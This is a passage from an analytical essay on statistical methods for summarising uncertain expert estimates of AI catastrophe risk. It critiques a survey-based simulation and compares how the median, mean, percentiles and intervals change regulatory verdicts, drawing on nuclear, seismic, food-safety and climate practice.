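Bates then ran 5,000 simulations. Each picked one respondent's answer at random for each step, independently of the other steps, and multiplied the six answers. About half of the results were below 3%, and about 5% were at 50% or more. The headline figure was 1.6%, the geometric mean of all the results. The essay says the figure dropped from 18.7% because the simulations account for uncertainty that earlier estimates had ignored. One very low answer makes the whole product low, and the other answers can't raise it because no probability exceeds 100%.

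That is true of any single run, but it can't lower the average across runs. When the draws are independent, the average of the products equals the product of the averages, as in the three-step example, where the mean stayed at 2.7%.

### Why the estimate fell to 1.6%

The table of steps and the headline both use a geometric mean of odds. To calculate it, one converts each probability $p$ into odds, $p/(1-p)$, multiplies the $n$ odds together, takes the $n$th root and converts the result back into a probability. Answers very close to 0% or 100% influence this mean much more than they influence the arithmetic mean. For answers of 50%, 99% and 99.99%, the geometric mean of odds gives 99.0%, while the arithmetic mean is 83%.

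In the survey, the averaging method raised the averages for the individual steps, where some respondents were almost certain. It lowered the average of the multiplied results, because many of them were close to zero. When a commenter asked for the same calculation with arithmetic means, Bates found that the six averages multiplied to 9.74%. The arithmetic mean of the 5,000 simulated results was 9.65%.

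The drop from 18.7% to 1.6% therefore came from two choices of average. Using arithmetic means instead of geometric means for the steps lowered the figure to about 9.7%, and using a geometric mean for the products then lowered it to 1.6%. Adding the uncertainty by simulation moved the arithmetic mean by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

The simulated distribution cannot have a mean of 1.6%. If 5% of the results are at 50% or more, those results alone add at least 2.5 percentage points to the mean.

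The headline should have been the arithmetic mean, 9.7%, if the simulated results are possible values of the true risk, weighted by how likely each is, because the total-probability argument then applies. One commenter illustrated this with a game that you win if two coins both come up heads. The first coin is fair. The second is equally likely to have a 2% or a 98% chance of heads, so your chance of winning is either 1% or 49%. The arithmetic mean is 25%, which is how often you would win if you played many times with a newly chosen second coin each time. The geometric mean of odds gives about 9%. If you used 9%, you would turn down a bet that pays $80 if you win and costs $20 if you lose, even though it's worth $5 on average.

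The analogy with the Fermi paradox fails for a similar reason. Suppose a coin toss decided whether there are 10 billion alien civilisations or none. The average is 5 billion, but there is a 50% chance that we are alone. The average is misleading because the question is whether any civilisations exist, not how many to expect. In the AI case, the simulated quantity is already the probability of the event, so its average is the answer.

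The essay later won a third prize of $25,000 in a second contest. Schukraft (2023) cautioned in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* that the judges didn't endorse every argument in the winning entries. The debate continued in the comments, where Zach Stein-Perlman argued that the headline figure should have been 9.7%. Jaime Sevilla defended the geometric mean of odds, arguing that it has the best record for combining different people's forecasts of complex events.

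Sevilla's point is a good one if the numbers are forecasts from different people, but most of the simulated results combined answers from up to six people and so weren't anyone's forecast. Bates had only a weak preference for the geometric mean and thought the Future Fund should put much less emphasis on summary figures of any kind. But the choice between these two averages decided whether the essay's estimate fell below the 3% the fund had named.

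### Mixing the respondents' answers

Sevilla considered the independent sampling a more serious fault than the geometric mean. A commenter on the original essay had made the same objection with two imaginary respondents. Aida gives each of the six steps a 10% chance and Bjorn gives each 99%, so their overall estimates are one in a million and 94%, which average 47%. If a simulation picks between Aida and Bjorn separately for each step, the average is only 2.6%, because almost every run includes at least one of Aida's low answers. One underlying disagreement, perhaps about how hard AI systems are to control, more likely affects all their answers. Picking separately makes sense only if they disagree about six unrelated things.

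Bates acknowledged in the essay that the method is "incredibly brittle to correlated parameters", but argued in reply that the correlations in the survey were too weak to change the conclusion. The correlations were stronger than chance would produce, but most involved the step about how hard it is to build safe systems. Another commenter proposed testing this directly by multiplying each respondent's own six answers and comparing the results with the simulation.

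| | Answers mixed across respondents | Each respondent's answers kept together |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 9.7% | 17.3% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 1.6% | 2.3% |

Some respondents skipped questions, so the two columns aren't perfectly comparable, but mixing the answers seems to have cut the arithmetic mean by nearly half. Bates judged that an error of this size didn't invalidate the result when the uncertainty spans a factor of ten or more. That's reasonable for the claim that the risk is very uncertain, but not for an estimate that someone will compare with 15%. The choice of average made a larger difference, a factor of six to eight in either column, so Sevilla's correction alone would have left the headline estimate at 2.3%.

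The geometric mean was also sensitive to a few extreme answers. Bates had to change answers of 0% to 1% and answers of 100% to 99%, because the odds would otherwise be zero or infinite. Dropping the highest and lowest tenth of the answers to each question, as a commenter suggested, raised the geometric mean from 1.6% to about 7% and left far fewer extremely low simulated results. Bates called this an important limitation that the essay had overlooked.

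An interval covering every respondent's view would have avoided the choice of average, but it would have been very wide. One respondent gave four of the six steps less than a 10% chance each, so that person's product was below 1 in 10,000. The average product was 17%, so the highest must have been at least that. The interval would have run from less than 0.01% to at least 17%.

### What the simulated worlds stand for

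Bates considered the shape of the distribution more important than the 1.6%. If we probably live in a low-risk world but might live in a very dangerous one, it's worth spending money to find out which and making separate plans for each. In one reply, Bates compared this to buying a house with a 10% yearly risk of fire and then hearing that houses wired by a certain electrician have a 50% risk and all the others about 1%. The owner should find out who did the wiring before deciding whether to replace it.

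This is a good argument for reporting a distribution, but only if the possible values correspond to something people could discover. A 10% risk can be split into a 50% chance that the risk is 19% and a 50% chance that it's 1%, or into a 10% chance that it's 99.1% and a 90% chance that it's 0.1%, or in any number of other ways. The split in the house example is useful because people could learn which risk applies by finding out the electrician's name.

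The survey doesn't show whether AI risk has a similar split. Each respondent gave a single number for each step, so someone sure that the chance was exactly 50% would give the same answer as someone who thought it was equally likely to be 1% or 99%. The spread in the simulation comes entirely from differences between respondents. The finding that about half of the "worlds" have a risk below 3% is the result of recombining 42 people's opinions at random. It could be a reasonable guide to how uncertain we should be, but showing that it is would take a further argument.

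Other commenters objected to the chain itself. Catastrophe in Carlsmith's model requires every step to happen, so each additional uncertain step lowers the estimate. Someone who thinks safety requires several things to go right could build the reverse model. With three such requirements, each with a 10% to 50% chance of being met, the midpoints give a 2.7% chance of safety and a 97.3% risk of catastrophe. One commenter expected a survey based on such a model to overestimate the risk as badly as the essay underestimated it, and suggested averaging over both kinds of model.

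Bates replied that Carlsmith's chain was the only suitable model with explicit probabilities found in a search of two forums, and that critics who preferred another structure should publish one. Bates had also tested a four-step version that merged some of the steps. Extremely low results became rarer, but a single low answer was still enough to bring the product down. The test left out routes to catastrophe that bypass the chain, such as a second AGI that escapes control after people have contained the first. Bates acknowledged this limitation and hoped to address it in another essay.

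## How the format changes the comparison with a risk tolerance

Like Bates, a regulator comparing an estimate with a risk tolerance must choose which summary figure to use. In the running case, the panel's median is 6 in 100,000 a year and the tolerance is 1 in 10,000. The table shows the result of the comparison under five rules.

| Rule | Result in the running case | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The median must be below the tolerance | 0.6 in 10,000 | Pass |
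| The mean must be below the tolerance | 1.6 in 10,000 | Fail |
| The 95th percentile must be below the tolerance | 6 in 10,000 | Fail |
| The exceedance probability must be at most 5% | 36% | Fail |
| The whole interval must be below the tolerance to pass, or above it to fail | 0.06 to 6 in 10,000 | No verdict |

Every row uses the same experts' answers about the same AI model, and only the rule differs. The mean and the exceedance probability also depend on assuming that the distribution is lognormal. The last row assumes that the panel endorses the two ends of its range but not any distribution between them.

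For the running case's lognormal, with median $m$ and $\sigma = 1.40$, the probability of exceeding a tolerance $t$ is

$$P(\theta > t) = 1 - \Phi\left(\frac{\ln(t/m)}{\sigma}\right) = 1 - \Phi\left(\frac{\ln(100/60)}{1.40}\right) = 36\%$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard bell curve below $z$.

Some of the rules are much stricter than others. If the range kept its proportions, the median would have to be below 100 in a million to pass the first rule, below 38 to pass the second, and below 10 to pass the third or fourth.

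### What each rule accepts

A regulator who uses the median accepts any system that is more likely than not to be within the tolerance, no matter how far its risk might exceed the tolerance otherwise. If a panel gave a 51% chance to no risk and a 49% chance to certain catastrophe, its median would be zero and the system would pass.

The median rule is the same as an exceedance limit of 50%, and the 95th percentile rule is the same as a limit of 5%, so the third and fourth rows of the table always agree. With either wording, the regulator limits the chance of approving a system that is over the tolerance, but not how far over it might be.

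The mean reflects how far the risk could exceed the tolerance. A 1% chance that the yearly risk is 1 in 100 counts as much as certainty that it is 1 in 10,000. A regulator who uses the mean therefore has to accept that the verdict can depend on a small, poorly understood part of the distribution.

The three panels that illustrated the case for a full distribution all had a mean of 1.6 in 10,000, but these rules treat them differently.

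| What the panel believes about the yearly risk | Median rule | Mean rule | Exceedance of at most 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is exactly 1.6 in 10,000 | Fail | Fail | Fail (100%) |
| It follows the running case's lognormal | Pass | Fail | Fail (36%) |
| It is zero (98.4% likely) or 1 in 100 (1.6% likely) | Pass | Fail | Pass (1.6%) |

The mean can be a stricter test than a high percentile, as it is for the last panel. The 95th percentile there is zero, but the panel gives a 1.6% chance that the risk is a hundred times the tolerance, which puts the mean at no less than 1.6 times the tolerance.

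A tail average closes this gap. In their October 2026 work on classifiers, Löhr and colleagues judge a decision by the average of its worst losses, such as the worst 5%, under the least favourable distribution in a credal set. If the share is 100%, this is the ordinary expected loss under that distribution. As the share shrinks towards zero, only the worst plausible outcome counts. They tested the method on classification and reinforcement learning, not on catastrophic risks, but a regulator could average the top 5% of a panel's distribution in the same way. The result is 13 in 10,000 for the running case and 32 in 10,000 for the panel that believes the probability is either zero or 1 in 100, so both would exceed the tolerance. A regulator who adopted this stricter statistic would probably want a looser tolerance.

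### Tolerances that don't name a statistic

A tolerance of "1 in 10,000 a year" is incomplete until the regulator specifies which figure must be below it. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) gives an example in which an AI system is acceptable for deployment because its estimated risk score of 0.18 is below the organisation's threshold of 0.25. The example doesn't specify what kind of estimate the 0.18 is. If it were the median of a lognormal distribution with a 90% range from a quarter of the median to four times the median, the mean would be 0.26, which is above the threshold.

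The omission is much older than AI regulation. The protection software at Sizewell B, a British nuclear reactor, was originally required to fail no more than once in 10,000 demands. *Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) recounts that experts could not agree that the evidence supported this figure with enough confidence. A review of the whole plant then found that 1 failure in 1,000 demands would be acceptable, partly because the plant had a simpler backup system, and the regulators accepted that. But it was never clear how confident they needed to be in either figure, or how they should treat the remaining doubt.

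Regulators can also allow for uncertainty twice without noticing. Koessler and colleagues suggest setting a stricter threshold to create a margin of safety, with a larger margin for more serious and irreversible harms. Suppose a regulator wants to keep the risk below 1 in 1,000 but sets the tolerance at 1 in 10,000 because estimates are unreliable. The running case's 95th percentile, 6 in 10,000, is below 1 in 1,000 but exceeds the tolerance. Comparing the percentile with the tolerance would count the same uncertainty twice, because both already allow for it.

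The tolerance needs a baseline too. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) reports that developers increasingly assess marginal risk, the difference in risk from a baseline, and that they choose different baselines. If each new model is compared with the one before, ten releases could each add 0.5 in 10,000 and stay within the tolerance, while the total risk rose by 5 in 10,000.

*CENTRY* (2026), a November proposal for monitoring AI risk continually, is more explicit than most. It combines a risk budget with a permitted excess and a confidence level, and gives a formula for how long the excess takes to fall permanently within the permitted amount. For example, if the proposal's measure of the excess starts at 1, shrinks by 10% per period on average, and has to stay below 0.01, the formula gives 74 periods for 95% confidence and 89 for 99%. This guarantee holds only if the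 excess shrinks at that average rate, which somebody has to establish separately.

### What 99% confidence leaves open

*Confidence* (Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright, 2007) shows that we can infer very little about the mean from a statement like "We are 99% sure that the yearly risk is below 1 in 10,000", even though it sounds like a comfortable pass. The paper is about dependability cases, the documented arguments that engineers make for relying on a computer system.

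Let $y$ be the claimed limit and $x$ the remaining doubt, so the panel puts a probability of $1-x$ on risks below $y$ and $x$ on risks above it. To find the highest mean that fits this statement, push each part of the distribution as far up as it will go. The first part ends up at $y$ and the second at 1, which is certain harm:

$$\bar\theta = \int_0^y \theta f(\theta)\,d\theta + \int_y^1 \theta f(\theta)\,d\theta \;\le\; (1-x)\,y + x = x + y - xy$$

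For 99% confidence in 1 in 10,000, $x$ is 0.01 and $y$ is 0.0001, so the bound is

$$0.01 + 0.0001 - 0.000001 = 0.010099$$

or about 1 in 100. The mean could be a hundred times the tolerance, and nearly all of it would come from the 1% doubt.

Few panels would think that the risk is either below 1 in 10,000 or a certainty. The bound allows for this only because the statement doesn't rule it out. If the panel could add that the risk is at most 1 in 100, the highest possible mean would fall to 2 in 10,000, still twice the tolerance. Bloomfield and colleagues consider adding such a limit, but warn that it is harder to defend than the worst case.

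Without such a limit, the doubt has to be smaller than the tolerance. A panel could guarantee a mean below 1 in 10,000 by being 99.991% confident that the risk is below 1 in 100,000. Bloomfield and colleagues doubt that real experts would ever claim 99.999% confidence, or that anyone would believe them if they did.

In the running case, the panel is 95% confident that the risk is below 6 in 10,000. That statement alone is consistent with a mean of up to 5.1%, over 300 times the lognormal's mean of 1.6 in 10,000. The difference comes entirely from the assumed shape of the distribution above the 95th percentile. If a panel publishes only a confidence statement, readers have to assume that shape themselves.

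The gap between confidence and the mean also appears with less extreme beliefs. Bloomfield and colleagues asked 12 experts to judge how often a safety system would fail. Three gave it a very high failure rate. The others were about 90% confident that it would fail on fewer than 1 in 100 demands, yet the mean of their judgments was right at 1 in 100.

A record without failures lowers the bound quickly at first. In an example from Bishop and colleagues, an expert is 99% confident that a system fails on fewer than 5 in 10,000 demands. The highest possible mean probability of failure is 105 in 10,000 before any testing and 5.7 in 10,000 after 50 demands without a failure, because a system that was almost certain to fail would have done so by then.

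The same formula applies to a yearly risk of catastrophe. If the panel is 99% confident that the risk is at most 1 in 10,000, one year without a catastrophe lowers the highest possible mean from 1% to 0.26%, and fifty such years lower it to 1.7 in 10,000. However long the record, the highest possible mean never drops below 1 in 10,000 unless the panel says more about its beliefs, for example that the risk may be exactly zero. The calculation also requires past years to be representative of future ones, which is hard to defend when AI systems change so quickly.

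Observation alone could not have supplied the 99% either. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) puts the testing needed for 99% confidence in a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 at 10,000 to 100,000 demands. Engineers can simulate that many demands on a reactor's protection system. Equivalent evidence for a yearly risk would require about 46,000 years without a catastrophe, so the confidence has to come from judgment.

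### Getting a verdict from an interval

When an interval contains the tolerance, the regulator needs another rule to decide. Suppose that deploying an AI model would bring benefits worth $1 billion a year, a catastrophe would cost $10 trillion, and holding the model back is worth zero. Deployment then breaks even at a yearly risk of 1 in 10,000, which is also the tolerance. Deployment has an expected net value of $940 million a year at the bottom of the panel's interval and an expected net loss of $5 billion a year at the top.

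*Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons* (Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues) contrasts three rules for choosing with a set of probabilities. If the set contains only one probability, all three give the same answer as ordinary expected value. All three also reject an option if another has a higher expected value under every probability in the set. In this example, that condition rejects neither option, because deployment is better at one end of the interval and holding back is better at the other.

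A regulator can still reach a decision with Γ-maximin, one of the three rules, by choosing the option with the best worst case, which is to hold the model back. Here this means comparing the upper bound with the tolerance. Troffaes (2007), in *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities*, also discusses the opposite rule, Γ-maximax, which compares options by their best case. A regulator using that rule would approve deployment.

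Some work on AI supports using the upper bound. Jackson and colleagues argue that setting or enforcing a threshold may require conservative assumptions and upper-bound estimates, whereas a lower bound may be enough for deciding which safeguards to prioritise. They also report a concern from their workshop that many current methods produce lower bounds, because they cover only some of the ways harm could happen. In the running case, if the panel had left out some routes to catastrophe, the result would still be a fail on the mean but might no longer be a pass on the median.

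A regulator who judges by the upper bound ignores the rest of the interval, so an interval from 6 to 600 in a million gets the same verdict as one from 599 to 600 in a million. If experts can't rule out very high values, as in the climate study, no model passes. The comparison is also less simple if holding a model back is dangerous too, perhaps because the model would have helped defend against attacks. The regulator then needs one upper bound for releasing the model and another for withholding it.

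The Hurwicz criterion, which takes its name from the economist Leonid Hurwicz, is a compromise between the best and worst cases. The regulator puts a weight $w$ on the upper bound and $1-w$ on the lower bound. In the running case, the system passes if

$$600w + 6(1-w) < 100$$

which means that $w$ must be below about 16%. Equal weights give 303 in a million, three times the tolerance.

The evidence doesn't determine this weight, so the regulator has to choose it and defend the choice. *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020) adds that the weights need not be fixed and could depend, for example, on the ratio between the two ends. One such rule takes the geometric mean of the ends, which is the midpoint on a logarithmic scale. This gives 60 in a million, so the system passes. Both midpoints seem even-handed, but the system fails if the regulator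 uses the ordinary one.

A regulator can also postpone the decision until more is known. Maximality and E-admissibility, the other two rules that Schervish and colleagues discuss, make this defensible because both leave deployment and holding back open. The two rules can give different results when there are more than two options. Suppose a limited release would have half the benefit and half the risk, plus a fixed cost of $100 million. Its expected value is $370 million at the bottom of the interval and minus $2.6 billion at the top. E-admissibility rules it out because it isn't the best option under any probability in the interval. Maximality keeps it because neither full deployment nor holding back is better than it under every probability.

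Declining to decide also has consequences, because the status quo continues in the meantime. A new model stays off the market and an existing one stays in use, even if both have the same interval. Waiting makes sense if a planned study could move one end of the interval past the tolerance. It makes less sense if nobody knows what would narrow the interval, or if the next test could widen it through dilation.

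A second, lower tolerance makes a straddling interval more informative. The running case's interval is entirely above 1 in a million, the level that ONR considers broadly acceptable, so the regulator knows that the risk isn't negligible, even without knowing whether it is intolerable. According to Koessler and colleagues, operators in many industries have to keep reducing a risk between two such levels until further reductions would cost grossly more than they are worth. A study group on nuclear software discussed a similar duty for uncertainty, to be "As Confident As Reasonably Practicable". That duty would suit this case well, although nobody had formally adopted it when Bishop and colleagues wrote about it in 2011.

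### Incentives to narrow or widen the range

Developers often produce or pay for the risk estimates that determine whether they can deploy a model. Koessler and colleagues warn that thresholds give developers a reason to produce artificially low estimates, and that the subjectivity of risk estimation makes this easy. If the estimate is a range, the benefit to developers of widening or narrowing it depends on the rule for comparing it with the risk tolerance.

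If the regulator looks only at the median, the width of the range doesn't matter, so a developer has no reason to narrow it, whether by honest research or dishonest reporting. Under the other rules for distributions, a narrower range helps the developer. In the running case, the median is 60 in a million and the 90% range is 6 to 600 in a million. With the same median, the system would pass the mean rule if the range were 11 to 316, and the 95th percentile rule if it were 36 to 100.

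A developer could reduce the reported uncertainty by paying for better evidence, which is what the regulator wants. It could also choose more confident experts or treat the errors in a chain of steps as independent. Both are much cheaper, and when the catastrophe is rare, the regulator will almost never be able to tell the difference from outcomes. A panel that reports its uncertainty honestly gets a worse verdict than an overconfident panel with the same median.

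For intervals, the developer's incentive depends on who has the burden of proof. If the developer has to show that the whole interval is below the tolerance, it gains by lowering the upper bound. If the regulator has to show that the whole interval is above the tolerance before banning a system, the developer gains by raising doubts that widen the interval downwards. An interval of 150 to 600 in a million would lead to a ban, but one of 90 to 600 would not. Under the Hurwicz criterion, both ends count, but the upper bound usually matters more when the interval covers several powers of ten. With a weight of 16% on the upper bound, halving that bound from 600 to 300 lowers the result by 48 in a million, while reducing the lower bound from 6 to zero lowers it by only 5.

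A regulator might respond by requiring a system to pass on both the mean and the exceedance probability. Singh and colleagues warn that combining requirements can open their mixing loophole even if each requirement works well alone, and the same can happen with experts. Suppose one expert gives a 1.6% chance to a yearly risk of 1 in 100, another gives an 8% chance to a yearly risk of 1.1 in 10,000, and both think the risk is otherwise zero. The system fails on the mean under the first expert's estimate and fails the 5% exceedance limit under the second's. If the developer averages their distributions with equal weights, the mean is 0.84 in 10,000 and the exceedance probability is 4.8%, so the system passes both tests.

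Checking how the estimate was made is probably a better remedy than more numerical tests. Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators verify the estimates or require developers to use more assessors, including outsiders. Participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop said that an organisation shouldn't audit a developer it has provided services to.

Koessler and colleagues also suggest dividing a risk into separate events and giving each to a different assessor. For a biological attack, one person might estimate the effect of AI on acquiring a pathogen and another its effect on releasing it. This makes it harder for anyone to steer the total, but the analyst can no longer see how one person's answers about the different events are related. If the analyst then assumes independence, the result favours the developer again.

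### How far an estimate should decide the matter

Koessler and colleagues think that a risk threshold should inform a decision without determining it, because AI risk estimates are still too unreliable to be the sole basis for one. If an estimate is over the threshold, the developer might have to commission further tests from outside evaluators, or notify its board or a regulator, who could have the power to veto deployment.

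This makes the choice of format less critical, because decision-makers can look at several figures together. In the running case, they could learn that the risk is probably within the tolerance, with a 36% chance that it isn't, and that high values pull the mean above the tolerance. That is more useful than "pass" or "fail". But some figure still has to trigger the notification, and in this case the median would not trigger it.

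Developers could also use this approach to evade the result. Koessler and colleagues would let a company keep its existing safety rules despite an unfavourable risk estimate if it had good reason to think the estimate unreliable. In the running case, the mean is above the tolerance only because the panel is so uncertain. The developer could cite that uncertainty as a reason to disregard the mean, and then deploy because the median is below the tolerance, even though the median is no more reliable.

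Frontier AI developers mostly use capability thresholds, which specify what a model must be able to do before extra safeguards are required. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* says this was still the usual approach in April 2026. Koessler and colleagues recommend relying mainly on capability thresholds for now and using risk thresholds to help set them. If developers do this, the choice of statistic affects how capable a model can be before the safeguards apply.

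Suppose that the running case describes a model at the third of five capability levels, and that each level triples every risk estimate in the range. The medians for the first three levels are then about 7, 20 and 60 in a million. A regulator who uses the median could allow models up to the third level without extra safeguards. The limit would be the second level if the regulator used the mean, which is 53 in a million at that level, and the first level if the regulator used the 95th percentile, which is 67 in a million there. Readers can't tell from a published capability limit which statistic the regulator used.

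## What regulators ask for when an estimate is uncertain

Regulators in some older fields publish the statistic they use. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) uses the mean, though it took several years to decide on that.

### The mean in nuclear regulation

In 1983 the NRC adopted safety goals for a two-year trial. One objective was that a reactor's yearly chance of a large-scale core melt should normally stay below 1 in 10,000. As with Sizewell B, the objective didn't specify which figure from an uncertain analysis had to be below the limit. According to the NRC's history of the goals, its advisory committee recommended in 1985 working towards a *mean* core-melt frequency of 1 in 10,000 a year. In March 1986 the committee complained that it could find no appropriate guidance on including uncertainty in decisions. It wanted best estimates with a full display of uncertainties, assumptions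 and omissions, but admitted that nobody yet knew how to use them in a specific decision.

The final policy, issued in August 1986, adopted mean estimates. It limits a nearby resident's risk of prompt death from a reactor accident to 0.1% of their risk of death from all other accidents, and sets a similar limit for cancer. The Commission added that using the mean doesn't remove the need to quantify and understand the main uncertainties.

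A staff paper, NRC (1999), describes this as an implicit way of considering uncertainty. Because the mean rises as a skewed distribution widens, a plant whose risk is less well understood faces a harder test. Means are also convenient because the mean risks from fires, floods and earthquakes add up to the mean total risk. Medians and percentiles generally don't add up this way.

NRC's guide *RG 1.174, Rev. 3* gives the working rules for operators who want to change something about a licensed plant. Its main test is how much the change would raise the yearly frequency of core damage.

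| Increase in core damage frequency | NRC's response |
|---|---|
| Less than 1 in a million | Considers the change without requiring a figure for the plant's total |
| 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 | Considers it only if the total is reasonably shown to be below 1 in 10,000 |
| More than 1 in 100,000 | Would not normally consider it |

Operators must also meet a second set of limits, ten times lower, for large early releases of radioactive material. They compare mean values with both sets of limits because the NRC developed the limits that way. A regulator who adopted the 1 in 10,000 limit but compared a median with it would apply a different and usually looser standard.

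The mean has to come from a calculation that treats shared errors correctly. Suppose a plant has two backup pumps of the same type, and engineers know their failure probability $p$ only to within a factor of ten either way. If $p$ is lognormal, as in the running case, the chance that both fail is larger than the square of the mean by a factor of

$$\frac{E[p^2]}{(E[p])^2} = e^{\sigma^2} = e^{1.96} \approx 7$$

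As with correlated errors in a chain of attack steps, this holds even if one pump's failure doesn't affect the other. The NRC calls this the state-of-knowledge correlation and lets operators ignore it only if they show that it doesn't matter to the decision. The AI risk models that treat their parameters as independent would need the same demonstration.

### What the mean leaves out

The NRC considers the mean adequate for uncertainty about a model's inputs, but not for doubt about the model itself or about what it omits. Operators have to show that reasonable alternative assumptions wouldn't significantly change the result. They don't have to test every conceivable model, because an alternative counts as reasonable only if the technical community broadly accepts it and it has at least as sound a basis as the assumption in use.

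If the analysis leaves out some scenarios, the operator can extend it, accept a stricter limit, or argue that the missing scenarios add too little risk to matter. A qualitative argument may be enough if the result is far below the limit, but not if it is close. The NRC also accepts that some contributions to risk, such as the effect of a badly run organisation, can't currently be assessed explicitly.

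The limits are "intentionally blurry". Reviewers look harder at a proposal as its result approaches a limit, and an operator whose result is slightly over can still argue that parts of the analysis were too cautious. The decision also depends on safety margins and on defence in depth, meaning several layers of protection so that one failure doesn't lead to disaster. The NRC wants these layers assessed partly by traditional engineering because the risk model can't include failures that nobody has foreseen.

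This flexibility doesn't extend to operators that are allowed to approve certain changes themselves. They must treat the limit as firm and take the case to the NRC if their result exceeds it.

### The earthquake dispute

Engineers designing a reactor or a dam need to know how often the ground will shake harder than a given level. Seismologists estimate this with a logic tree. Each fork represents a choice between models, such as different estimates of how often a fault slips, and each branch has a weight. Each path through the tree gives a curve showing the yearly frequency of shaking above each level, so the result is a set of weighted curves.

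McGuire, Cornell and Toro (2005), in *The Case for Using Mean Seismic Hazard*, argued that anyone who needs a single curve for a decision should always use the mean. They considered this consistent with modern interpretations of probability and with precedents from safety goals and cost-benefit analysis. Roger Musson also favored the mean. Norman Abrahamson and Julian Bommer (2005) instead described the hazard by percentiles of the bundle of curves.

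One objection to the mean is that the branch weights can't be probabilities, because the models may overlap and the tree may not contain the true one. Musson (2012) replied in *On the nature of logic trees in probabilistic seismic hazard assessment* that this is a problem only if a branch is taken to represent a model as "true". A weight can instead be the probability that a model is the one to use.

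Marzocchi, Taroni and Selva, in *Accounting for Epistemic Uncertainty in PSHA*, a paper on probabilistic seismic hazard analysis, defended the percentiles with an example about coins. Tim has two biased coins, which come up heads 40% and 30% of the time. Tom has three, with rates of 70%, 70% and 80%. If someone picks a boy at random, and then one of his coins, the chance of heads is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{0.4+0.3}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{0.7+0.7+0.8}{3} = 54\%$$

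If the coin is chosen again before each toss, 54% of the tosses will be heads in the long run. But the earthquake problem is like tossing one unknown coin over and over, so the long-run rate is 30%, 40%, 70% or 80%, not 54%. Marzocchi and colleagues conclude that the mean hazard isn't the true hazard, and that the spread of the branches shows where the true hazard may lie.

They are right about the long run, but this doesn't refute the case for the mean. Someone betting on the next toss should still use 54%, and the engineers' decision is more like that bet. Marzocchi and colleagues go too far when they treat the mean as no more legitimate than the median or mode as a single summary. That may be reasonable for describing a distribution, but the total-probability argument favors the mean for calculating an expected loss.

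Their argument is stronger for testing a forecast. If the coin is one of Tom's 70% coins, a hundred tosses will produce about 70 heads. If each toss had a 54% chance of heads, a result that high would occur about once in a thousand times, so a tester who had only the mean would reject the analysis, while one who had all the branches would see that it included the right coin.

The percentiles also have a weakness, because they depend on how the analyst divides uncertainty between randomness and ignorance. A seismologist can treat earthquakes in a poorly known region as random events spread over the whole area, or can model an uncertain number of faults at uncertain locations. The mean hazard comes out about the same, but the second model treats much of the randomness as ignorance, so its percentiles are much further apart. Two teams with equal knowledge could therefore publish very different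 ranges, and a regulator who judged by the 95th percentile would favor the team with the cruder model.

### Which mean?

Agreeing to use the mean left open which quantity to average. Bommer and Scherbaum (2008) suggested in *The Use and Misuse of Logic Trees in Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis* that it may be more rational to average the shaking than its frequency. Suppose two equally weighted models put the shaking with a yearly frequency of 1 in 10,000 at 0.2 g and 0.8 g, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. Averaging the shaking gives 0.5 g. If doubling the shaking makes it a quarter as frequent in both models, averaging the frequencies instead gives 0.58 g as the level with a mean frequency of 1 in 10,000, and a building designed for that level would have to be stronger.

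A regulator who turns a risk tolerance into a capability limit for AI faces the same choice. Suppose each capability level triples the risk, and one expert thinks the risk reaches the tolerance at level 2, while another thinks it does at level 4. The average is level 3, where the first expert puts the risk at three times the tolerance and the second at a third of it, so the mean risk is 1.7 times the tolerance. Averaging the levels is therefore more lenient than averaging the risks, though it looks just as fair.

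### What engineers did next

Many seismic-hazard studies give the expected shaking for the mean, the median and various percentiles, as Douglas, Ulrich and colleagues note in *Comparison of the Ranges of Uncertainty Captured in Different Seismic-Hazard Studies*. The mean has remained the usual target for nuclear sites. Ake, of the NRC's research office, says in *Uncertainties in Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analyses for Regions of Low-to-Moderate Seismic Potential* that the main objective of any such study is a defensible, unbiased estimate of the mean.

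The experts still have to give a range. At Yucca Mountain, the proposed site of a nuclear waste repository in Nevada, researchers dug more than 50 trenches to look for traces of past earthquakes. Even so, the expert teams' estimates of how often large earthquakes recur on one nearby fault ranged from once every 20,000 years to once every 270,000 years. The gap between the mean and median hazard grew as the shaking became rarer. Ake warns that a study that doesn't capture this kind of uncertainty may also get the mean wrong.

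To remedy this, a committee sponsored by the NRC, the Department of Energy and the power industry developed a formal procedure in the 1990s for using experts. The procedure distinguishes experts who argue for a model from those who evaluate all the models, and requires peer review throughout. The committee concluded that how a study is organised matters at least as much as its technical details.

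### Bounds in food safety

The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) accepts estimates that are less complete than a full probability distribution. Under its 2018 guidance on uncertainty, scientists who can't justify an exact probability may give a range or a bound, such as "less than 5%". They can also combine bounds without specifying how the underlying errors are related.

Suppose experts think there is at most a 10% chance that heavy consumers eat more than 200 grams of some food a day, and at most a 5% chance that the food contains more than 0.5 milligrams of a contaminant per kilogram. Daily intake of the contaminant can exceed 0.1 milligrams only if at least one of those quantities is above its limit. The chance of that is at most 15%, whether or not the two quantities are related.

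This would suit an AI panel that can defend a few limits but not a full probability distribution. It also gives a regulator an exceedance probability, or at least an upper bound on one. But the bound rises with every uncertain factor. If each of six factors had a 5% chance of exceeding its limit, the panel could guarantee only that the product of the factors has at most a 30% chance of exceeding the product of the limits. To reduce that bound to 5%, the panel would need to be more than 99% confident in each limit.

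### Likelihood and confidence in climate reports

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) uses two scales. The first assigns probability ranges to words, so "likely" means 66% to 100% and "very likely" means 90% to 100%. The second runs from very low to very high confidence and reflects how good the evidence is and how much the experts agree.

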